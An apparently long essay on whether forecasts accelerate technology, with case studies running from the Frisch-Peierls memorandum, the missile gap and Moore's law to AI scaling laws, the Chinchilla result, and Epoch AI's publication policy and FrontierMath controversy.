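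Weart suggests this may have changed the course of the war. German physicists measured graphite for themselves, concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. *Piles of piles* also treats the German measurement, by Walther Bothe, as an error with profound consequences.

More recent work makes this hard to believe. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. They put absorption in Bothe's graphite at 7.7 millibarns (a measure of how large a target each nucleus presents to a neutron), compared with 3.2 for pure carbon and 4.1 for the graphite that an American company made for Fermi's first reactor in 1942. Bothe had overestimated absorption by about a fifth, but his graphite did contain a lot of boron, which absorbs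 neutrons strongly. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had stopped in January 1940. American physicists also nearly gave up on graphite before they learned of an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania.

The secret value, which Fermi and Anderson had measured at 3.0 millibarns, also matched a 1939 prediction by Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist. Publishing it might have led German physicists to look for purer graphite, but they had little to make it from. Park and colleagues therefore treat the choice of heavy water as rational. Their argument doesn't cover the British or Soviet programmes, which Weart thinks publication could also have redirected.

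German physicists also did little with a more important clue. In June 1940, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson described in the *Physical Review* the first step towards plutonium, a second possible bomb material. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, report that German scientists read the paper, and that a German army review of February 1942 discussed the new material's prospects at length. Yet the discovery did not affect the project's technical work.

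### A wrong estimate that changed policy

In early 1940, physicists who thought about an atomic bomb mostly imagined using tons of natural uranium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees at the University of Birmingham, instead asked what the critical mass of pure uranium-235 would be, meaning the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface.

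Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, assumed that almost every collision splits a nucleus and that each split releases 2.3 neutrons. A neutron would then travel 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting a nucleus, and the critical radius would be 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. For a metal sphere with a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, the mass is

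*M* = (4/3) × π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 600 grams.

Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern value of the critical mass as about 46 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls overestimated how readily neutrons split uranium-235, so they underestimated how far a neutron travels before splitting a nucleus. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, a radius about four times too small gave a mass 77 times too small. They also estimated that 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, producing the real critical mass would take 460 days instead of the six days implied by their figure.

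They had no evidence of a German bomb project, but the underlying data were public, so they thought there might be one. They urged the government to start production at once, so that Britain could answer a German bomb with the threat of its own. They also asked for secrecy, because any rumour that linked uranium separation to a bomb "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines".

The government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to check the idea. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian says that the committee's July 1941 report estimated a bomb would need 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium, and that Churchill decided on this basis to build one. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee expected a bomb in about two years.

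Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, locked the British report in a safe without showing it to the members, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. With help from Ernest Lawrence, a leading American physicist, he got the message to Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research. Bush briefed President Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* notes that Bush did not wait for an American committee to finish confirming the British conclusions.

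This is about as strong as historical evidence of causation gets, because we can trace the estimate from person to person until a president acted on it. The exact number seems to have mattered little, since the governments needed to know only that a bomb would take kilograms rather than tons. The MAUD committee raised the estimate nineteenfold, to about a quarter of the modern value, and both governments still went ahead.

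Others were getting close to the same idea. Lawrence raised the possibility of a similar bomb in an American report of July 1941. In an unpublished paper, the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated a critical mass of 10 kilograms, using a formula that Peierls had published before writing the memorandum. Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish the formula. Because others were so close, the memorandum probably brought the American decision forward by months, perhaps a year. That may still have been decisive, since the first test took place in July 1945 and Japan surrendered in August.

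Germany never had an equivalent of the memorandum, and Popp and colleagues conclude that it never started a bomb programme. This isn't a clean test of the memorandum's effect, because they also find that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means and that even a few plutonium bombs would have required an aggressive start by about mid-1940.

### Silence as a signal

From the summer of 1940, a committee of American physicists screened papers on fission before publication, and the subject soon disappeared from the journals. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, found no new American papers on nuclear physics and rightly concluded that there was a secret project, according to The New York Review of Books' 1995 review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. In April 1942, he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

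The story illustrates Bostrom's warning that secrecy can reveal what it is meant to hide, but it is a much weaker example of acceleration. A Soviet agent had already sent the MAUD report to Moscow in October 1941, and nobody there acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. More intelligence followed, and the reviewer thinks it unclear whether Flyorov's letter alone would have made a difference. In *Bomb geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg attribute the Kremlin's interest to the intelligence reports.

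Stalin's government ordered new uranium research on 28 September 1942, but the effort stayed small. The main laboratory had a staff of 100 in 1944, including support workers, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). Stalin began a crash programme only after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima. By then, spies had supplied technical details that Flyorov could not have inferred from missing papers. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that this intelligence saved the Soviet project about a year.

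### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies had to estimate how soon it would have large numbers of intercontinental missiles. In 1958, they judged that it could deploy 100 about a year after its first few, and 500 a year or two after that. These were estimates of what Soviet factories could produce if the leadership gave missiles priority. In public debate, they became a prediction that a "missile gap" would soon leave the United States exposed, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

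Better measurement corrected the overestimate of Soviet missiles. American spy planes had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union, but from August 1960 satellites returned film that covered far more of it. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians usually put the real number at four.

The estimates clearly affected the American missile programmes through the rivalry channel, but they didn't create them. Work on the land-based Atlas and the submarine-launched Polaris had begun before Sputnik. Fear of a gap affected how many missiles the United States bought and how quickly. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed but approved more Atlas squadrons. In early 1961, Kennedy raised the planned Polaris fleet from 19 submarines to 29 and doubled production capacity for Minuteman, a newer land-based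 missile.

The American build-up continued after the missile-gap forecast was corrected, which makes it harder to blame the forecast. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, yet the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines. Pressure from Congress and the armed services explains part of this. McNamara said in a 1967 speech that the United States was also insuring itself, because the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many. Satellites could count launchers but could not reveal Soviet plans, and McNamara said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about those plans.

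### Moore's law

In April 1965, Gordon Moore, research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, argued in the magazine *Electronics* that at any time there is a number of components per chip at which each component costs the least. Putting fewer on a chip wastes packaging, while putting more on makes too many chips faulty. This number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for another decade and reach about 65,000 by 1975, a thousandfold increase (2¹⁰ = 1,024). In 1975, Moore revised the forecast to a doubling every two years.

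By the 1990s, the chip industry was planning around Moore's law. A chip maker can't introduce a new generation until the suppliers of printing machines, chemicals and test equipment are ready, and each supplier has to begin years ahead. The American industry published shared roadmaps from the early 1990s and an international one from the end of the decade, with target dates for each generation and lists of problems to solve first. The roadmaps worked much like self-consistent forecasts, since the industry was likely to meet a date if everybody prepared for it. They also show that the measurement channel can be useful, because the target was what customers wanted.

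The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies expected their rivals to keep up with the trend and sustained it by investing to keep up themselves. The historian Paul Ceruzzi replied in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* (2005) that the trend held steady through decades of political and economic upheaval, which suggests that the technology has a logic of its own. Physics did help a great deal, since for about thirty years smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Each generation also lowered the cost of a component, which brought in new customers to pay for the next.

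The roadmaps provide some evidence that expectations affected the pace. The 1994 American edition expected chips with features of 0.18 micrometres in 2001, and the 1997 edition moved the date to 1999. Companies had treated the published schedule as the pace to beat. But the trend was several years old when Moore described it, so the forecast can't have started it. Belief couldn't keep it going indefinitely either. Intel, which Moore had co-founded, admitted in 2015 that its two-year cycle had slipped to about two and a half years, and its next generation of chips arrived years late. Without the roadmaps, chips would probably have improved along a similar path, with more delays while one supplier waited for another, though this can't be tested because there is no second chip industry for comparison.

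### Cases picked for their results

Historians write about these forecasts because they mattered, or seemed to. *New report* (2015), from the AI safety institute MIRI, is selective in the same way. It presents a case study of Szilard and begins with the predictions that came true. Suppose that one technology forecast in 200 changes its own date. Anyone looking for striking examples will find that one, while the other 199 go unnoticed. These cases show that a forecast can speed up a technology, but not how often it happens. Assuming that every AI forecast has an effect like the memorandum's would greatly exaggerate the risk.

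A report's effect may depend a lot on who reads it. The MAUD report led to a decision in London within weeks, sat in a safe in Washington until Oliphant arrived, and had no effect in Moscow for about a year.

The memorandum is a poor comparison for leading AI developers because Frisch and Peierls wrote for officials who had no bomb programme and little reason to think one feasible, whereas these companies are already building advanced AI. A government that hasn't yet decided whether to fund a national AI project is closer to the British government of 1940. The chip roadmaps are relevant to AI because chip factories, power stations and data centres take years to build. Their owners have to commit money before they know what AI developers will need, so a forecast that all of them believe could lead them to build sooner and at the same time.

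## Scaling laws: research that both predicts AI progress and guides it

Scaling laws give AI developers much more practical guidance than Moore's law gave chip makers, who got a pace to keep up with but no method for making smaller transistors. A forecaster can use a scaling law to estimate how well a language model will predict text given a future computing budget, and a developer can use the same formula to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on. If research that predicts AI progress has ever sped it up by revealing a method, scaling laws are the most likely example.

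### From translation software to GPT-3

Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published the first broad evidence in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). They trained leading systems for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data. In all four areas the error followed a power law, which means that each doubling of the data cut the error by about the same percentage. For German-to-English translation, the cut was about 8.5 percent. Better designs lowered the error but didn't change how steeply it fell as the data grew.

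Hestness and colleagues had commercial reasons for their work. They complained that better designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany", and presented more data and compute as a lower-risk way to improve products. They also wanted to know in advance what a given improvement would cost.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), written with policy in mind, estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Over that period it grew more than 300,000-fold, compared with the sevenfold growth Moore's law would have given, mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. In the same post, OpenAI argued that the trend made work on safety and misuse urgent, recommended that governments fund more academic AI research, and invited readers to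 apply for jobs at OpenAI.

*On AI and Compute*, a commentary on this analysis, at first took it as evidence that powerful AI was closer than people thought. The trend didn't hold up well as a forecast. Lohn and Musser (2022) judged in *AI and Compute* that developers could not sustain such growth for long, and a later estimate for 2012 to 2022 put the doubling time at 5.7 months.

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published the paper that made scaling laws famous, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and measured the loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text. Ten times as much compute, allocated well, cut the loss by about 11 percent. The trend held across many orders of magnitude, and details such as the number of layers hardly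 mattered.

Besides making this forecast, Kaplan and colleagues worked out how best to use a given amount of compute. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers should also end training well before the model stopped improving, which would reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute than the usual practice of training almost to that point. Four months later, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2.

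Also in May 2020, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the operations that successive image-recognition systems needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 system that set off the boom in deep learning. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less compute, so algorithmic efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law made each operation about 11 times cheaper. Multiplied together, the two gains made matching AlexNet nearly 500 times cheaper. The figure of 44 is somewhat sensitive to how long AlexNet was trained, and would have been 30 if its creators had stopped once the system had nearly reached its final accuracy.

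Hernandez and Brown said that measurements like this could help industry leaders and policymakers decide how much to invest in AI. The study gave developers little technical guidance, since the more efficient designs were already public, so it was most likely to speed up AI by encouraging people to spend more on it.

### The 2022 formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the 2020 advice on how to spend compute was wrong. They worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One of their three methods fitted this formula to the results:

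*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first term, 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as the model grows. The third is the extra loss from limited training data, which only more text can reduce.

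Parameters and tokens compete for the same compute. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to learn from the error, so the total is

*C* = 6*ND*.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind had spent 5.76 × 10²³ operations on Gopher, its largest language model at the time. To find the best model for that budget, replace *D* with 20*N*:

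5.76 × 10²³ = 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*²

*N* = √(4.8 × 10²¹) ≈ 69 billion parameters

*D* = 20 × 69 billion ≈ 1.4 trillion tokens

DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, was four times as large as the new rule recommended and had trained on about a fifth as much text. To test the rule, DeepMind used the same amount of compute to train a model called Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
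| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited training | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Loss according to the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's penalty for limited training is larger than Chinchilla's penalties for limited size and limited training combined. So according to the formula, no model trained on 300 billion tokens, as Gopher was, could have matched Chinchilla, however large it was.

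Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on the MMLU benchmark and Gopher scored 60 percent, even though the difference in their losses looks tiny. In 2021, 73 forecasters had predicted that the best score would reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. Chinchilla also took much less computation to run, because it had only a quarter as many parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the earlier mistake partly to the training schedule, which sets how quickly a model adjusts as it learns. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all its models regardless of how long they trained, which distorted comparisons between short and long runs. Many of its models were also very small, and the best allocation for small models is a poor guide to the best one for large models.

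### How much the recipe mattered

The mistake is useful evidence because other developers copied it. After the 2020 paper and GPT-3, several of them trained very large models on about 300 billion tokens, which Hoffmann and colleagues attribute to the influence of both. Besides Gopher, these models included Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion. This is one of the clearest cases of developers acting on published scaling research. But the advice was inefficient, so publishing it probably led developers to build larger models and waste some of the compute they used to train them.

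By a rough estimate from the formula, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with less than a third of the compute. The compute behind leading models has been growing four- to sixfold a year, so the better recipe gave the same gain as eight months to a year of that growth.

That is an upper limit on how much publishing it advanced AI, at least for models of Gopher's size. Reallocating a compute budget gives a one-off gain, and others would probably have found it before long. In one test, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the new rule beat the old one using less than a five-hundredth of Gopher's compute, which means many groups could have run at least that comparison.

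The formula is less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive. With 100 times Chinchilla's compute, a developer should train a 700-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, and its loss should be about 1.81. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers will have that much in a little over three years. But the formula doesn't show what a model with that loss can do, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. Developers can therefore use the formula to choose a model's size and amount of training data fairly exactly, but forecasters can only use it to predict when models will reach a level of loss, which few people outside the field care about. This makes scaling laws harder to defend as a contribution to timelines research than they would be if they predicted abilities directly.

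### Did talk of short timelines lead to scaling?

In the 2021 online debate over whether forecasters should keep quiet, one participant claimed that discussion of short timelines had some effect on scaling-law research, and that this research had some effect on OpenAI's decision to scale up aggressively, which noticeably sped up progress. The participant said the effect wasn't huge and guessed that the benefits of public discussion still outweighed the harm, but thought others could reasonably conclude the opposite.

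One person replied that this might have been a good reason for caution in 2017, but not in 2021, when the case for scaling was already public. Another suggested that there might still be other important ideas to give away. Nobody in the exchange offered documents or testimony for the causal claim, so it needs checking one step at a time.

Some circumstantial evidence supports the first step, from talk of timelines to scaling-law research. The people involved knew each other. Kaplan and colleagues thank the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for discussions and comments on drafts. OpenAI thanked the forecaster Katja Grace for help with the 2018 analysis of compute. Danny Hernandez, who wrote that analysis with Dario Amodei, had worked on forecasting at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned about AI risk. Hernandez and Brown built on a 2013 study in which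 Grace found that better algorithms had often contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), which Jared Kaplan co-wrote, acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy. But it appeared a year after the well-known 2020 scaling laws paper and GPT-3's training, so the grant can't have caused either. Thanking a forecaster for comments also doesn't show that the forecaster inspired the research, and the research may well have influenced the forecaster instead.

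The evidence against the first step is stronger. Baidu's researchers had found power laws in 2017 while trying to improve products, and they cited a 2001 language study whose results seemed to follow one too. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), by Jonathan Rosenfeld, comes from separate academic research on how much error changes as models and datasets grow. Kaplan and colleagues note that a paper with similar predictions appeared just after they had finished their own. Since independent groups were so close to the same result, talk of timelines could hardly have brought the discovery forward by more than several months. Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University as well as a researcher at OpenAI, and in the 2020 paper he and his colleagues compare their formulas to the ideal gas law and hope for a deeper theory behind them. Scientific curiosity seems a sufficient motive for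 their research.

The second step, from the laws to OpenAI's decision to scale, is much better supported. Several of the researchers later founded the AI company Anthropic, which says that members of its founding team developed the scaling laws in 2019 and then led the effort to train GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". This account comes from people who did the work, though Anthropic wrote it years later and has some interest in its founders' reputation for foresight. The papers' author lists are consistent with it. Tom Brown, for example, worked on the scaling laws and was the first author of the paper on GPT-3.

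But OpenAI also had other reasons to believe in scale. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) collects several statements from its leaders. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, recalled that the team behind OpenAI's game-playing system kept expecting to reach a limit but never seemed to. In the summer of 2019, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever said that with enough compute and data, AI "will do amazing things". By then, OpenAI had also set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money that larger models would need. And developers had been using rapidly growing amounts of compute since 2012, years before anybody had a reliable formula for language models. OpenAI was therefore already moving towards larger models, though the scaling laws probably made GPT-3 a less risky investment and persuaded some people to approve a larger version.

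Whether OpenAI's decision sped up the whole field depends on what its rivals would have done without it. Branwen is the best-known source for the view that they would have waited. The scaling hypothesis is the idea that simple neural networks will become generally intelligent if developers make them large enough and train them on enough varied data. Branwen described it as an important truth that OpenAI was betting on and others dismissed. To Branwen, Google Brain seemed too practical for such a bet, and DeepMind seemed to expect to need new algorithms for each part of the mind. Both had the money and chips but lacked conviction, in Branwen's view. Five months after GPT-3's announcement, Branwen could find no rival model of the same general type with more than 17 billion parameters, about a tenth of GPT-3's size.

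Some readers concluded that without OpenAI, nobody would have built such models for years. Others replied that models were already growing everywhere and that cheaper hardware would have led someone else to do the same. Later events partly support both views. Rivals took a year or more to build models of GPT-3's size, which suggests that OpenAI had a real lead. But several then did so in quick succession, so they may have needed little more than to see GPT-3 work.

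The working model seems to have persuaded them more than the formulas did. Baidu's results had been public since 2017, yet OpenAI was the company that built GPT-3. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Even GPT-3 didn't persuade some companies, and one commentator claimed that Meta took scaling seriously only after ChatGPT. In 2020, Branwen asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race and doubted that it would. An editor's note on the essay from October 2025 gives the answer as "Roughly, yes."

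The claim looks half right. Scaling-law research probably made large language models arrive sooner, perhaps by more than a year if rivals were as reluctant as Branwen believed. But most of that effect came from developers who studied their own models and acted on what they found. Public talk about timelines probably contributed little, and no public document or first-hand account shows that it changed a decision at OpenAI.

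### Scaling laws since Chinchilla

The 20-to-1 rule is now mainly a reference point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users also pays for every answer, so it may prefer a smaller model that it has trained for much longer. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the rule's ratio.

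Developers also have more ways to use compute. The formulas of 2020 and 2022 describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, leading developers have used a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and for letting models reason longer before they answer. A forecaster who looks only at parameters and tokens would miss much of the recent progress, and a developer who followed only the 2022 formula would be far behind.

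Researchers still publish on pretraining. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed DeepMind's data and challenged the confidence intervals around its results. DeepMind had estimated one exponent at 0.46 and published a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455, which is implausibly narrow for a few hundred training runs and excludes the rounded estimate. The problem affects the formula's constants more than the advice to use more data, which DeepMind's other two methods also supported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tests the law again. Other researchers published work in 2025 on how scale affects models' robustness, which matters for safety.

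The leading companies have become more secretive about their largest models. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training compute, citing competition and safety. It also said it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. So the company was still using scaling laws to forecast its own progress, but it no longer published enough detail for readers to copy its methods.

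Outside analysts therefore have much less to reveal to the leaders. Epoch AI has to estimate OpenAI's compute spending from press reports, satellite images of a data centre, and assumptions about rental prices and the length of training runs. In one case it allowed for 90 to 165 days of training, whereas OpenAI can look up the true figure.

Outsiders can still find mistakes, as the reanalysis of DeepMind's data shows. In 2020, an outsider who noticed the flaw in OpenAI's allocation could have saved every leading developer a lot of compute. Another such discovery is less likely now, because the leading developers run far more experiments than they publish and outsiders can't inspect the recipes they use.

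## Epoch AI: the record of one forecasting institute

Epoch AI is the outside group most likely to have sped up AI by explaining what drives it. It runs public databases of training compute, chips and data centres, and studies what could hold back AI progress. It started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models.

*Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) introduced the group as a formal organisation. The group's mission was to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would be developed, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. It wanted to inform grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers, and it worked closely with Open Philanthropy, which also funded it. People in the 2021 debate had distinguished between research on "when" and research on "how", and Epoch's mission included the "how", which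 is the riskier of the two.

### A policy for harmful findings

Two days after the launch, a reader asked how Epoch decided what to analyse and how to present it. The reader thought such work could be extremely useful, but worried that it might get many people excited about scaling up models. *The Economist* had just shown Epoch's compute data under the title "The blessings of scale".

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, replied with the organisation's publication policy:

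1. Any member of staff can object when a colleague announces a plan to publish something.
2. The staff discuss the objection, and don't publish if they conclude that the harm outweighs the benefits.
3. If they can't agree, they ask trusted partners for advice.
4. They share some of the unpublished work privately, case by case.

Another reader asked how often anybody had objected. Sevilla recalled three in-depth discussions about particular pieces of work, none of which had led to a substantive change. But he also recalled at least three cases in which Epoch had dropped a project or edited information out of an article, partly to avoid drawing attention to a topic, a risk Bostrom would call an attention hazard.

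So by then the staff had changed several things on their own judgement, before anyone needed to object, while the formal procedure had changed nothing of substance. This is a sensible way for a policy to work, since an idea is much easier to abandon than a finished paper. But outsiders can't check it. Sevilla even thought it was bad policy to ask organisations whether they had secret projects, because those that did might have to lie. The policy also relies on staff who worry about speeding up AI. If they come to worry less, they will object less, and Epoch will publish more under the same rules.

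Sevilla wished more people in AI would think about how publications can do harm, but he felt that people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss these subjects openly. He argued that talk about scaling was unlikely to lead major companies to invest much more, because "there are already huge incentives".

Sevilla made this argument five months before ChatGPT, when it was weaker than it is now. According to Branwen, the same incentives had not been enough to make Google and DeepMind scale up in 2020. But GPT-3 seems to have done more than any chart to change minds at companies like these, so Sevilla was probably right about the largest companies. His argument applies less to investors and governments.

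### FrontierMath

Besides publishing charts, Epoch has given a developer a benchmark. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. According to Our World in Data (2026), the main set has 300 problems in three tiers of difficulty, and a fourth tier has 50 exceptionally hard ones. A model can write and run Python code while it works, and it gets one point for each correct final answer, with no partial credit. Only 12 problems are public, mainly to show researchers how the test works.

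The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath, and OpenAI paid for the rest. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems, and it can see every question and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI therefore got a measuring tool that its competitors didn't have.

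The public learned of these terms in stages.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before November 2024 | Epoch pays mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem. It tells some of them that an AI company is funding the work, but doesn't name OpenAI. |
| 7 November 2024 | Epoch publishes its paper on the benchmark without mentioning OpenAI. |
| 20 December 2024 | Epoch adds a line to the paper thanking OpenAI for its support. About seven hours later, OpenAI announces its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of 25 percent. Earlier models had scored 2 percent. |
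| January 2025 | After public criticism, Epoch discloses who owns the problems and how much OpenAI can see. |

The criticism began with *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a forum post complaining that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in the replies. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But Epoch admitted in its own statement that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. Some contributors would have turned the work down if they had known.

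Whether any of this sped up AI depends on what OpenAI did with the problems. It used them to test o3 in-house. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3.

The critics had two worries about this. Training on the answers would inflate OpenAI's score and mislead forecasters, but it wouldn't do much to speed up AI. The more serious acceleration risk is that OpenAI would use the benchmark honestly, to find out which of its experiments worked. A company that has the problems can run them on dozens of trial models, keep whatever raises the score and repeat. If it had to send each finished model to Epoch instead, it would get only one score for it, too late to guide the experiments.

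A rough calculation suggests that FrontierMath was not much use for this at first. A model that solves 2 percent of 300 problems gets 6 right. If a researcher finds a change that raises the true success rate by half, to 3 percent, the expected gain is three more correct answers. But if the answers are independent, luck alone typically shifts the difference between two runs by almost four, so the researcher would need many runs to tell a real improvement from luck. For a model that solves 25 percent, the same proportional improvement adds about 37 correct answers, while luck typically shifts the difference by only about 11.

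So a very hard benchmark becomes a good guide for developers only once their models can solve a fair share of it. McAleese's denial covers only o1 and o3, which OpenAI developed when the benchmark was new or didn't exist yet. FrontierMath would have been more useful for later models. OpenAI also went on to commission harder problems, presumably for some purpose. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* suggests that a company would have little use for a valuable, uncontaminated test except to guide its development or advertise its results. Advertising may well have been a large part of OpenAI's purpose.

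OpenAI could also have managed without Epoch. One outside estimate put the cost of the benchmark at between $400,000 and $2 million, which OpenAI could easily have spent on hiring mathematicians directly. But it would have struggled to buy Epoch's reputation. People often accept lower pay from a nonprofit, and some contributors thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous abilities. The secrecy therefore matters to the question of acceleration as well as honesty, because it may have got OpenAI a better benchmark than it could have got under its own name.

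### Claybrough's question and Sevilla's answer

In early 2025, Jonathan Claybrough asked publicly whether Epoch was making AI catastrophe more likely. Claybrough argued that Epoch was telling investors and policymakers that AI would have a huge economic impact and which bottlenecks to work around, and that it was building benchmarks for developers to optimise. Epoch's staff had also talked at length on a podcast about AI replacing human workers within five to ten years, without hinting at any danger. Claybrough wondered what funders who cared about AI risk were getting for their money, and offered several charitable explanations, including that Epoch might simply be saying what it thought was true.

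Sevilla replied that he took the risks seriously and had helped start Epoch partly to get evidence about them. Over the previous two years he had become more sceptical because of how society had reacted to AI and what he had seen while taking part in risk evaluations, and because AI was developing more gradually than he had expected a decade earlier. He now worried more about a few companies controlling AI, and about how ordinary people would keep their wealth in the very long run, than about a violent takeover by machines. He favoured slightly faster development, though he felt "very nervous" about this and called his own beliefs brittle.

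Epoch's managers had chosen not to talk publicly about the risks because they disagreed among themselves, didn't want to put off people sceptical of AI risk, and found the evidence too weak to write about. Sevilla thought Open Philanthropy funded Epoch mainly for evidence to use in its own models. Two of Open Philanthropy's senior people had praised Epoch's paper on algorithmic progress for that reason.

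He accepted part of the charge that Epoch's work speeds up AI. He wrote that Epoch was willing to make some trade-offs, such as publishing FrontierMath and a paper on distributed training (dividing one training run among many chips) that "plausibly speed up AI development". In return, he expected reliable evidence to improve how people talk and make decisions about AI.

This is the best single piece of evidence that an institute like Epoch can speed up AI, because a director has little reason to exaggerate the harm his own organisation does. But Sevilla judged only that the effect was plausible. He didn't say how large he thought it was, or name a developer that had built something differently after reading the paper. He also didn't directly answer the point about investors, which was the broadest part of Claybrough's charge because it covered nearly everything Epoch publishes.

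Others defended the podcast, saying its small audience already knew the arguments about risk. Claybrough's supporters replied that if well-informed people never mention a danger, listeners will conclude that it isn't serious. If they are right, the same data on AI progress could make people more or less cautious, depending on what its presenters choose to discuss.

### Three researchers start an AI company

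On 17 April 2025, three people from Epoch announced a company whose product was meant to make AI more capable. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". They noted that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, and wanted to achieve the growth from automation "as soon as possible".

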